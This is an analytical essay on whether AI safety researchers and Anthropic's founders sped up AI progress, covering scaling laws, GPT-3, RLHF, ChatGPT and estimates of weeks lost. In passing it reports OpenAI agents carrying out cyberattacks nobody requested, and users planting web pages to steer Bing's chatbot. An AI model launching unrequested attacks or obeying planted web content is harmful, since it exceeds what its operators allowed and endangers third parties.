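Here C is the computing power used in training, and C₀ is a constant the researchers estimated from their experiments. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%.

Suppose a model starts with a loss of 3, meaning it typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 5%. With a thousand times as much computing, the loss falls to 2.1 and the typical probability rises to 12%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing. The loss falls slowly, but small reductions had come with large gains in what models could do. GPT-2 could do a rough job of summarising text and answering simple questions, although nobody had trained it specifically for either task.

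The formula mattered to investors because it made the return more predictable. A lab could train a series of cheap models, fit a curve to their losses, and estimate the loss of a model costing a hundred times as much before paying for it. It could then tell an investor roughly how much improvement in loss the next $10 million would buy. The lab could not predict which new abilities would appear or whether customers would pay for them, so investors still took some risk.

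Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that several of the company's founders made the idea of scaling precise in 2019, and that the results partly justified training GPT-3, an effort the same team led. Kaplan, McCandlish, Amodei and Tom Brown, four of Anthropic's seven founders, co-wrote the scaling paper.

Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had noticed the pattern before OpenAI. They reported in December 2017 that the errors of several kinds of network, including language models, fell predictably with more data. But they did not follow their paper with a model on the scale of GPT-3, whereas OpenAI released GPT-3 within months of its own paper. The combination of a published formula and a working example was probably what accelerated AI capabilities.

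### GPT-3 and the plan to stay ahead

OpenAI had warned that people might misuse GPT-2 to produce disinformation, and withheld the full model for about nine months. A larger model would be more dangerous in the same way. According to Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should nevertheless scale its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. If OpenAI was well ahead, it could use its lead to make the model safe. Bostrom had described this advantage of a long lead in 2017.

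Microsoft was about to supply OpenAI with a supercomputer containing 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen a large number. Amodei wanted to use all of them for one model. Hao reports that many colleagues doubted this would work, and some argued for scaling more gradually, which they considered more measured and scientific. Other leaders supported him for their own reasons. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wanted to test his belief in scaling transformers, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman wanted to take the biggest gamble available.

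Safety researchers had helped to scale OpenAI's language models for their own experiments, and those models also helped OpenAI raise money from Microsoft. Microsoft's executives already favoured an investment, but Bill Gates was unimpressed by OpenAI's game-playing systems and robotic hand. He wanted an AI that could read books and answer questions about scientific ideas. In April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2, and he softened enough for the deal to go through. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

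GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Despite the plan to hold the model back, OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and began offering customers access in June. Hao reports that several people, including Amodei, complained privately to board members about Altman's handling of the Microsoft deal and GPT-3's deployment. They felt he had let dissenters believe they had a say when the outcome was already settled.

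Amodei's argument for speed depended on delaying the release, which he could not guarantee. A safety researcher who helps a company build something can't count on deciding what the company does with it. The paper alone would have weakened OpenAI's lead, because it showed competitors that a much larger model of a familiar kind would learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

GPT-3 impressed researchers at other labs more than it impressed their managers. At Google, Jeff Dean, who led its research division, urged staff to pool their computing power for one giant model, but the company's leaders did not act on the idea. Researchers at Meta asked for more resources but did not get them. Chinese companies became more interested in large models, but treated them as one project among many. DeepMind did shift resources towards language models, and Irving, a safety researcher, had helped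 bring this about. He moved there from OpenAI in October 2019 and soon circulated a memo he had brought with him, which argued for the benefits of scaling language models. According to Hao, most companies fully committed to large models only after ChatGPT.

### Would others have scaled anyway?

People with no particular interest in alignment developed both the transformer and generative pre-training. At OpenAI, Sutskever officially directed the work and had reasons for scaling besides safety, and Radford was as central to GPT-2 as Amodei. If the safety researchers had refused to take part, these people would still have had the basic idea and much of the computing power.

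Other companies were also training larger models. Nvidia built one with 8.3 billion parameters in 2019, Google built one with 11 billion later that year, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020. These projects make it hard to believe that language models would have stayed small without Amodei's team. But they all came after GPT-2, and Nvidia's was an enlarged version of GPT-2's design, so they may have partly resulted from OpenAI's work. GPT-3 was also ten times the size of Microsoft's model.

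A critic of Anthropic argued in 2025 that no company except OpenAI was prepared to train transformers on so much text. Google had invented the transformer but did not commit to scaling language models until ChatGPT alarmed it. A Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody in China would have received a billion dollars to develop the technology without a clear idea of the product. The critic guessed that something like ChatGPT arrived at least a few years earlier because OpenAI existed.

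This is good evidence that executives were slow to act, but it supports the critic's case less than it seems to. If Google, Meta and the Chinese companies remained unconvinced after GPT-3, then GPT-3 did not start the general race by itself. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI about two years before ChatGPT's release. They made ChatGPT much easier to build, but other people decided to release it as a free public website. A fair estimate of the acceleration has to divide responsibility among all of them.

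#### The view inside OpenAI

Christiano described the reasoning of his former colleagues in an online discussion before GPT-4 came out. Many people at OpenAI and elsewhere thought that better hardware and research outside OpenAI would largely determine when dangerous AI arrived. They cared much more about who built it and how. They also tended to worry less than Christiano about alignment and more about geopolitical conflict, and to expect that very little useful safety research could be done so many years in advance. On those assumptions, bringing AI forward by a month would do almost no harm.

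One reader asked how they could treat progress as something that happened elsewhere when so much of it was happening inside OpenAI, and why a lab that cared so much about who built AI would publish its methods. Both are fair questions. Hardware limits what anyone can train, but it does not determine how soon a company decides to spend $10 million on a single model.

Some people at OpenAI thought acceleration might even be useful because of an overhang, meaning unused potential that builds up while progress is slow and can later be released quickly. If labs spent $1 million on each training run for years although the chips and money existed for a $1 billion run, a lab that finally noticed could use a thousand times as much computing at once. On the formula above, the loss would then fall by 29% in one step. If labs instead increased spending tenfold at a time, the world would see two intermediate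 models and have some chance to react. For the same reason, Christiano preferred a world in which training transformative AI costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion.

The critic replied that buying more chips causes companies to make more. Microsoft built data centres for OpenAI, and Nvidia expanded production when its chips ran short. The overhang may therefore grow again as fast as a lab uses it up. This objection is much stronger for recent years than for 2019. Nvidia still earned more from video games than from data centres then, and would have improved its chips regardless of GPT-2.

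In hindsight, Christiano thought the overhang effect was real. He guessed that it outweighed all the extra work the existing safety community would have done if AI progress had been slower five years earlier. But he thought other downsides of acceleration were larger still, including the lost time in which that community could have grown. He concluded that OpenAI had accelerated AI meaningfully and had given this downside too little weight, although many safety-minded employees had objected to particular decisions. He also suspected that people had found the arguments for acceleration convincing partly because they wanted to. But he thought LessWrong readers greatly overestimated the damage.

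### Leaving to found Anthropic

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI in December 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Daniela Amodei said in a talk at Stanford that they were "running towards something" and wanted an organisation that put safety and responsibility first (McDowell, 2026). Hao gives more weight to distrust of Altman and to Dario Amodei's wish for more control over how AI developed.

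Hao also reports that the scaling laws gave the founders a reason to hurry. The cost of training a frontier model would keep rising, so a new company had to start soon or lose its chance to compete. One of the people who left told her, "we're on a clock." The founders had helped show that more computing power produced better models, and they now had to raise enough money to keep up with competitors acting on that finding.

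In March 2023, Anthropic explained why it worked on frontier models. It argued that the most serious dangers might arise only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods, such as debate and Constitutional AI, need large models. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its answers according to a written list of principles. Anthropic also argued that researchers have to see how safety methods and dangers change as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them will convince the world.

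These are good reasons to study large models, but only the first requires the largest ones. A lab a year behind the leaders could still test debate and measure how a method's success changes with model size. Anthropic answered that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It added that a lab needs practice building safety research into real products. Christiano had made a similar argument in 2018, but he thought researchers could work at a good second-rank lab until a dangerous system was near.

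Anthropic also acknowledged that safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It wrote that it must make every effort to prevent this, and called its position a balancing act. Unlike Open Philanthropy's explanation of its grant to OpenAI, this was a public statement of the worry by an organisation whose own work raised it. Anthropic said it generally did not publish research that improved capabilities, a change from its founders' practice in 2020.

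Anthropic's reasoning also depended on uncertainty about how hard alignment is. The company described optimistic scenarios, in which existing methods are nearly sufficient, intermediate scenarios, in which success is possible but takes a great deal of work, and pessimistic scenarios, in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. An employee wrote on LessWrong that staff views averaged out to roughly equal odds for each, and called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic case "absolutely terrifying".

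A reader discussing Anthropic's essay there objected that a single lab could not hedge between these scenarios, because scaling quickly is harmless in the optimistic case and reckless in the pessimistic one. The reader noted that models had gone from almost no success at adding three-digit numbers to 80% after a slight increase in size, and argued that if nobody could predict this, nobody could predict deception either. The reader wanted labs to stop scaling until they understood how GPT-4's abilities had emerged from a model like GPT-3.

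The objection is hard to answer on Anthropic's own premises, because surprising jumps are as much a reason to delay building larger models as to study them. A partial answer in the employee's comments is that Anthropic was also trying to produce dangerous behaviour in models much weaker than the people overseeing them. That work gives some of the benefit of frontier research without the same risk.

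#### Holding back Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude, its chatbot, in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began deploying Claude only after ChatGPT came out, explaining that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed.

Some readers of Anthropic's essay thought the company deserved considerable credit for not releasing a chatbot first. Start-ups normally rush to market, and an earlier release could have brought Anthropic a great deal of money and publicity. One reader remained uneasy because a smaller gap implied that Claude was still somewhat ahead. An employee had told this reader that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front but not at it, so that its research would be relevant without intensifying the race.

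Another reader questioned whether holding Claude back had worked, because they believed OpenAI employees had learned how good it was. The reader gave a probability of about 30% that someone at OpenAI developed ChatGPT in substantial part because of a Claude demonstration. If so, Anthropic contributed to the rush without releasing anything, though OpenAI still made its own decision to launch. An outsider's guess is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible because researchers at the two companies knew each other well. A defender replied that a secret model does less harm than one competitors hear about, and that a public launch does the most harm.

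#### From second place to first

Some people thought Anthropic had promised restraint beyond a single model. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about that model, reports that Dario Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Open Philanthropy's main funder, the impression that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The post adds that this was never a firm public commitment. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a summary on another forum, makes the harsher claim that Anthropic's leaders let early investors and staff believe the company would release only "second-best" models.

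In April 2023, a month after the essay on safety, TechCrunch reported on a leaked pitch to investors in which Anthropic sought a billion dollars over 18 months to build a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the day. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, people argued about whether the release broke the supposed promise. One commenter noted that Claude 3 did worse than a recent version of GPT-4 on some tests, and thought that Anthropic had only ever said it would stay on the frontier.

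That argument no longer matters much. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race just as its chief executive was asking for a slower one. People who worried about races had taken comfort in the difference between matching the leaders and passing them, but Anthropic's commercial success removed that comfort.

### "Moderate accelerationists"

The critic who wrote in 2025 charged that Anthropic's founders had "acted in effect as moderate accelerationists", meaning that they repeatedly sped up AI while giving mistaken reasons for thinking this improved safety. The critic's two main examples were scaling GPT at OpenAI and then founding a company that competed on capabilities. In the critic's view, each brought powerful AI so much closer that nothing else the founders did could compensate.

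The critic admitted that the essay was unbalanced and left out many positive contributions. More importantly, the critic thought general AI could not be controlled well enough to stay safe, and concluded that the details of Anthropic's safety research mattered little or not at all. If that assumption is right, almost any acceleration was a mistake. The evidence that the founders sped up AI is good whether or not the assumption is true, but the claim that they did more harm than good depends on it, or at least on the belief that little can be learned from experiments at the frontier.

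Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defended the strategy by describing what he calls a race to the top, in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and competitors copy it to attract the same staff, customers and publicity. He said he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He believes Anthropic has reduced the total risk from AI in this way.

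Some independent evidence supports this. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that promised stronger safeguards as its models reached certain levels of capability. OpenAI and DeepMind soon published their own policies, although the British government had also asked leading companies for them before a summit. The critic considered all these policies too weak and noted that Anthropic later loosened its own. Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third, but in May 2025 it released a model under the third without having publicly defined the fourth.

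Amodei conceded the central point of the charge, writing that the race to the top works better for the company in front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thought that Anthropic had made many mistakes in handling this tension but that its record justified the strategy, because it had several times given up revenue or part of its lead. Outsiders cannot easily check how much these sacrifices slowed the company down.

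#### When is time most useful?

By September 2026, Amodei wanted to slow AI down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI was now speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

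He did not think the people who called for a slowdown in 2023 were right. In his view, models at that time could not act coherently in the world or significantly deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like learning about human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". If he is right, the years lost to early scaling were worth little, because researchers could not have used them well.

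This defence fits poorly with the original reason for scaling. If the models of 2023 were bacteria, GPT-2 and GPT-3 could hardly have taught anyone much about aligning dangerous systems. Amodei's aim in 2018 was more limited, and OpenAI did learn from those models how to train on human feedback. But a critic can reasonably ask why it was worth hurrying to learn this.

The harm from early acceleration also depends on what else changes over time. Suppose GPT-3 brought every later model forward by a year. Safety researchers would still have the same number of months between the first informative model and the first dangerous one, but those months would come a year earlier, when fewer people were working on safety and governments had done less to prepare. This is why Christiano counted lost growth in the safety community among the larger harms, and why the lost year matters, though less than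 a year taken from the end would.

### Advice on taking a job at a frontier lab

Anyone persuaded by the charge has to decide whether to work for these companies. In 2022, 80,000 Hours asked people in the field whether someone who wants to reduce the risk should take a job that advances capabilities, and published their conflicting answers anonymously. In 2025, 80,000 Hours was still recommending that talented engineers consider Anthropic. *What could be more topical on the EAF* reports the opposite advice, that applicants should treat Anthropic as an ordinary frontier lab competing on capabilities and not as an organisation that puts its safety mission first.

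How strongly the worry about acceleration applies depends on the job as well as the employer. Anthropic divides its research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes models better at any task. Alignment capabilities research, such as RLHF, develops ways of training models to be helpful and honest, and is often commercially valuable. Alignment science tests whether those methods work and examines what happens inside models. For someone who accepts the worry, the objection is strongest to capabilities research, debatable for alignment capabilities research and weak for alignment science.

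However, people do not necessarily stay in one category. Daniela Amodei told her audience at Stanford that all seven founders had worked on a mixture of capabilities, safety and policy at OpenAI. The commercial effect also extends beyond a person's own research, since even a test that reveals a model's faults can help to sell the next version. According to McDowell, Amodei said that safety had until recently been entirely compatible with good business, because companies want reliable models.

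Amodei wrote, while making a different point, that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. Critics had long suspected that a reputation for safety would draw able people to frontier labs, and his experience confirms that it does. Some of these recruits would otherwise have joined a competitor, so they moved capabilities research from one lab to another without adding to it. Others might have stayed in universities or never worked on AI, and their arrival did speed up capabilities research. No published figures show how many belong to each group.

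### Better algorithms and the blame for scaling

The case against Anthropic's founders has mostly been about computing power. In December 2026 Kaplan, lead author on the scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a reason to revise it. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, had dominated capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which was less than outsiders had typically guessed. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, pointed out that "most" leaves room for the very largest models to have used more.

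Some of the improvement came after pre-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's article for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. They had almost the same loss after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, scored 149. The scaling laws of 2020 describe only the loss, so they don't account for these gains.

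Better data has also made training more efficient. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined publicly known training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text datasets from each of those years. Over that period, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer models and methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used about 1/30,000 as much computing as GPT-3, so the proportions may be different at the frontier.

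These findings weaken the claim that today's AI is powerful mainly because a few safety researchers decided to make models bigger, but they don't make that decision unimportant. Kaplan was writing about recent years, whereas GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 mainly in size and data. Even 10^26 operations is about 300 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

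Algorithms and scale are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small models and a great deal in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A field that had kept its models small might have tried such a method and rejected it.

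Finding better algorithms also takes computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. In this model, a lab that doubles its computing power for experiments but keeps the same researchers progresses 37% faster. The exponents are rough guesses, but the general point is sound, and it matters for the history because investors who paid for larger models also paid for the experiments that made smaller ones better.

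Kaplan's statement therefore shifts some of the blame from scaling to Anthropic's research on better methods, but doesn't remove it. If better methods account for most recent progress, that research matters more than the size of Anthropic's models, and the policy of not publishing it becomes more important too. Not publishing keeps the methods from competitors for a while, but it doesn't slow the development of Anthropic's own models.

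## ChatGPT and the estimates of time lost

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website. The bank UBS estimated from web-traffic data that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application up to then. About 13 million people visited it each day that month, more than double the December level. The companies that had hesitated after GPT-3 now committed to large models. Hao reports that Google's leaders were alarmed and later merged Google Brain with DeepMind.

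ChatGPT is central to the worry because OpenAI trained it with RLHF. If RLHF caused its success, a method from safety research had set off a worldwide surge of investment in AI. In late January 2023 Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and Oliver Habryka challenged it in the comments. Over the next few weeks they and others argued about why ChatGPT had succeeded, how much investment it had brought into AI, and how much sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result.

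### What made ChatGPT a success

Habryka wrote that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. That overstated his case, because ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a newer model that Christiano considered a significant improvement on GPT-3. Christiano gave more weight to how people encountered ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users, anyone could try it, and few people had noticed how good language models had become since 2020. He expected a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Ajeya Cotra also thought the main attraction was a free and convenient chat window. She guessed a chatbot built from imitation and clever prompts would have impressed journalists and investors about as much.

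OpenAI's earlier models allow a rough comparison.

| Model | Underlying model | Further training | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | GPT-3 | None | Developers |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Imitation of good answers, including model outputs that reviewers rated highly | Developers |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | RLHF with a reward model | Developers |
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | RLHF with a reward model, for conversation | Free website |

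If RLHF was the main cause, text-davinci-003 should be far better than text-davinci-002. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. Someone who had used OpenAI's models on most days for a year reported that the big jump in quality came between davinci and text-davinci-002, and that the next step was much less clear. Another user disagreed. He had given text-davinci-002 several informal Turing tests, with poor results, and on the day ChatGPT came out he quickly felt that it was better at dialogue.

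These are a few people's impressions, and the comparison has other faults. OpenAI said it generally used the best data available when it trained each model, so the two models may have learned from different text. One user was most struck by how much longer ChatGPT could keep track of a conversation, which may have had nothing to do with RLHF. More importantly, text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings, so the comparison measures only what a reward model and reinforcement learning added to a simpler use of human feedback, not the total effect of human feedback. The large jump from davinci to text-davinci-002 doesn't isolate that total effect either, because it combines human feedback with a better underlying model.

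Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which often called itself Sydney, appeared in February 2023 and soon became known for hostile replies. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations alone, without RLHF. Habryka reasoned that, if so, the next-best method had produced something "economically unviable", and RLHF made the difference between a successful product and a failed one.

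Bing was a poor test of RLHF's importance, even if Gwern guessed correctly. One commenter thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, since Bing repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, although neither of those had RLHF. Bing could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find to steer its behaviour. It also ran on an early version of GPT-4, a stronger model than ChatGPT's, yet it was a worse product. This supports Habryka's general view that the later stages of training matter commercially, but it doesn't show that RLHF was the missing stage.

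In the discussion of Bing, one participant guessed that RLHF does little to improve a chatbot's good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a chatbot largely by how well it avoids bad answers. In that case, comparing ordinary answers from text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 would miss most of RLHF's commercial value. Habryka had argued something similar before Bing appeared. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they said controversial things, and that imitation gave developers less control over this than RLHF did. Christiano disagreed, and thought the biggest problem was that the underlying models were far weaker.

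There is better evidence that public release was necessary. Anthropic had a very similar chatbot months earlier but kept it private, and it got almost no attention. People had been able to use text-davinci-002 through OpenAI's developer tools since about March 2022, and the general public took little notice. But public release may not have been the only necessary cause. The boom might have come later if ChatGPT had lacked any one of a good underlying model, a free website, or enough training to keep it from embarrassing OpenAI.

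OpenAI later published a list of its models that describes how it trained text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and its report on GPT-4 shows that RLHF barely changed exam scores. Neither explains why 100 million people started using ChatGPT. To find out, OpenAI would have had to offer some of the public a chatbot trained only by imitation, on the same free website, and count how many returned. The InstructGPT experiment comes closest. Contractors preferred the RLHF model to one trained on demonstrations about 73% of the time, a bigger gap than Christiano's phrase "nearly as well" suggests. But they were judging single answers, so the experiment didn't measure whether people would choose to come back.

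### From dollars to weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and by raising OpenAI's value. He attributed at least half of this to RLHF. When the UBS figures appeared, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by another 50%.

Christiano thought $10 billion was far too much. OpenAI's founding, GPT-3, Google's early reluctance to scale and Microsoft's willingness to invest had all affected spending on AI too. If each got credit on this scale, he argued, the total would be many times larger than the real variation in investment.

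He later noticed a flaw in this objection. When many independent causes push investment up or down, the squares of their effects add up. A hundred causes that each typically move investment by $10 billion produce a typical total swing of √(100 × 10²), or $100 billion, rather than $1,000 billion, so there is room for many $10 billion causes. Another commenter pointed out that counterfactual effects can add up to more than the whole even without any randomness. If a company needed both of its founders, losing either one would have meant losing the company's whole value, so their separate effects sum to twice that value. The same would be true of RLHF and the free website if ChatGPT's success required both.

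Much of the remaining disagreement turned out to be about the size of total AI investment. Habryka put it at $200–500 billion in 2023, including internal spending by Google and Microsoft, which would make $10 billion 2–5% of the total. Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly, and said he would probably agree to a figure of that size.

A third commenter thought the total was too high. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar of salary, each would be paying about 55,000 people $300,000 a year to work on AI, but those companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees each. The commenter guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion between them. This lower estimate doesn't weaken Habryka's argument, because it makes the same $10 billion more important, at 20% of the total.

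#### Christiano's conversion

Christiano estimated that 2–5% more investment might bring general AI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the extra money lasted only one year. He named factors the estimate depends on, such as how fast investment was already growing and how quickly extra money stops helping, but did not publish a calculation.

The one-year figure is easy to check. If progress were proportional to money, 2–5% more money in a year would produce 2–5% more progress, or one to two and a half weeks' worth. But doubling a budget does not double progress, because skilled people are scarce and researchers duplicate each other's work. An estimate of less than a week is therefore reasonable, though one twice as large would be easy to defend. The figure for a lasting increase is harder to check. It is low if the extra 2–5% continues for a decade, but reasonable if investors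 would soon have spent the money anyway.

Christiano estimated the effect of not releasing ChatGPT at 1–4 weeks, after allowing for everything else he could think of. Habryka estimated a total of 8–16 weeks. He thought money attracted by ChatGPT would go more directly towards general AI than most AI spending, and guessed that this made each dollar three to five times as harmful. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had enormously changed the race between companies.

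Habryka did not say how likely that was or how much time would be lost, so the table uses invented numbers, a 10% chance of a lasting race that brings general AI a year closer. This adds 5.2 weeks to the expected time lost.

| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's conversion of $10 billion | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Each dollar counts three to five times as much | 3 weeks | 10 weeks |
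| Plus a 10% chance of losing a year to a race | 8 weeks | 15 weeks |

The result is close to Habryka's total. It would be 4 to 11 weeks with a 2% chance of such a race, and 19 to 26 weeks with a 30% chance. The chance of a lasting race can therefore matter more than anything the two men calculated, and nobody had good evidence about it in early 2023. Habryka said he also worried about the number of companies involved. He thought Microsoft and Google were much less careful than the existing leading labs, and that regulation would be harder to pass once both had committed themselves. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that small competitors cannot afford, and that a frightened public might demand them.

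Christiano thought public understanding of what language models could do would have caught up by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he was right, ChatGPT brought that understanding forward by no more than 15 weeks, and general AI by less than that, because some progress in chips and research does not depend on public excitement. His estimate of one to four weeks is well within that limit. Habryka's estimate of 8–16 weeks requires either that nearly all progress depended on the excitement or that ChatGPT did something GPT-4 would not have done. The second is possible, since OpenAI might have offered GPT-4 only to developers, as it had GPT-3.

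#### A few days, or a few months

Christiano later added a footnote with what he called a wild guess about his own share. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He granted that this was in some sense a big acceleration for one person. But he did not think bringing a ChatGPT-like awakening forward by a week did major harm, because so little work to reduce the risk was being done in a typical week of 2018.

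If Habryka was right that at least half of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF, then RLHF accounted for at least four to eight weeks of lost time. That is roughly ten times Christiano's figure, but Christiano was estimating the difference his own work made, given that others would eventually have done it, while Habryka was estimating how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's effect.

In 2023, a critic of frontier labs guessed at a still larger effect: that Anthropic's existence had brought powerful AI forward by three to five months, mostly because competition had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. He thought that releasing a product a month early brings powerful AI forward by at least a month, since each release attracts money and talent that produce the next one.

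The person he was arguing with called this a big leap and described two ways investors might respond to a product. They might need some time after the first exciting demonstration, in which case an earlier demonstration brings everything forward. Or they might respond to how capable the best visible AI is, in which case ChatGPT's release date hardly matters as long as GPT-4 arrives on schedule. The critic expected the truth to lie in between. He added that the companies already in the race had plenty of money to keep working at full speed for those few months, and that a later ChatGPT release would also have delayed policymakers' attention. These are good reasons to doubt that releasing ChatGPT months earlier brought general AI forward by months.

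The number of users is the only measured quantity behind the estimates, but they still narrow the dispute. If every arrival date in the next 50 years is equally likely, as in the earlier example, losing even 16 weeks would reduce slow safety research's chance of finishing in time by only about 0.6 percentage points. Someone who thinks RLHF was a real step towards safe AI could accept that loss, but even a one-week loss should be unacceptable to anyone who thinks RLHF achieved nothing for safety.

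### Would others have done it anyway?

Christiano's low estimate depends on the claim that RLHF would have arrived anyway. Habryka found this hard to reconcile with earlier conversations. He said that for two years he had told people that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling AI, and that they had defended the research mainly by denying this. They had not argued that others would do the same work, and some had claimed that it would probably not happen without them. He recalled Christiano reasoning that if a lack of human feedback were really holding back products, people who cared about capabilities would already be working on it. Habryka added that he might be misremembering.

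Christiano replied that he had never thought RLHF wouldn't be developed. He thought it was worth doing early, before it mattered commercially, so that researchers could start on the next problem. The two accounts are compatible, because a person can believe that companies will eventually want a method but don't need it yet. But if Habryka's memory is accurate, people working on RLHF underestimated how soon companies would need it. His recollection is also some evidence that critics foresaw the commercial effect, though he quoted no written record of it.

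Habryka pointed out that when ChatGPT appeared, almost two and a half years after GPT-3, no lab focused on capabilities had built its own system for RLHF except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Christiano answered that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and done this or something equally good. Habryka did not count Schulman as independent, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up products. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have stayed away, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

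Böhm and others independently trained a summariser on human evaluations in 2019, so OpenAI's safety team was not alone in having the idea. But building a reliable system is much harder than having the idea. The evidence fits a delay of a year or two better than a delay of a few months or RLHF never being developed, and in that time companies might also have found cruder substitutes. Christiano thought that in a world without RLHF, such substitutes would most likely have worked just as well.

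He also volunteered an argument against his own work that he found more convincing than Habryka's. Most of the research that was supposed to build on RLHF did not work well with models of GPT-3's size. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, and was wrong by about a factor of 100. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on methods suited to small models in the meantime. This lowers the value of the head start, which was the main benefit that was supposed to justify the lost days.

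#### Conjecture's objections

Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) criticised the defence about three weeks after the exchange began. Conjecture, an AI safety company, quoted Christiano because he had been unusually open about his reasoning. It argued that research is not an efficient market in which someone quickly picks up every good idea. Few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure. A step that seems obvious to one researcher may not occur to others for years.

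Conjecture's example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step to get better answers. According to Conjecture, a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years before it spread, and labs then trained models to use it. A commenter doubted that this delay had slowed anything down. He thought the trick became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, and that researchers who wanted a model to solve mathematics problems would have tried it anyway. An idea can go unused because nobody has noticed it or because it does not work yet, and it is also unclear which explanation applies to RLHF. Christiano's 2017 prototype failed because the language model was too weak.

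Conjecture also argued that a small early gain has large effects later, because AI progress is exponential. Its graph showed two rising curves, one starting slightly higher and reaching a lethal level of AI much sooner. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected in the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* that the gain in the graph was not small, because it was worth between a third and a half of the time remaining.

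The mathematics is on Shah's side. Suppose capabilities C grow at a rate proportional to their current level:

dC/dt = kC

If a discovery multiplies C by 1.01, every later level arrives earlier by ln(1.01)/k. When capabilities double each year, k is 0.69 and the gain is about five days, whether the discovery comes today or in ten years. Conjecture's staff replied that $2 billion of extra investment growing at 20% a year becomes far more than $2 billion after ten years. It would grow to about $12 billion, but everyone else's investment would grow by the same factor, so the lead in time would stay the same.

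Another participant suggested that the objection might work if progress were hyperbolic, meaning that it speeds up more steeply than an exponential. A simple version is:

dC/dt = kC²

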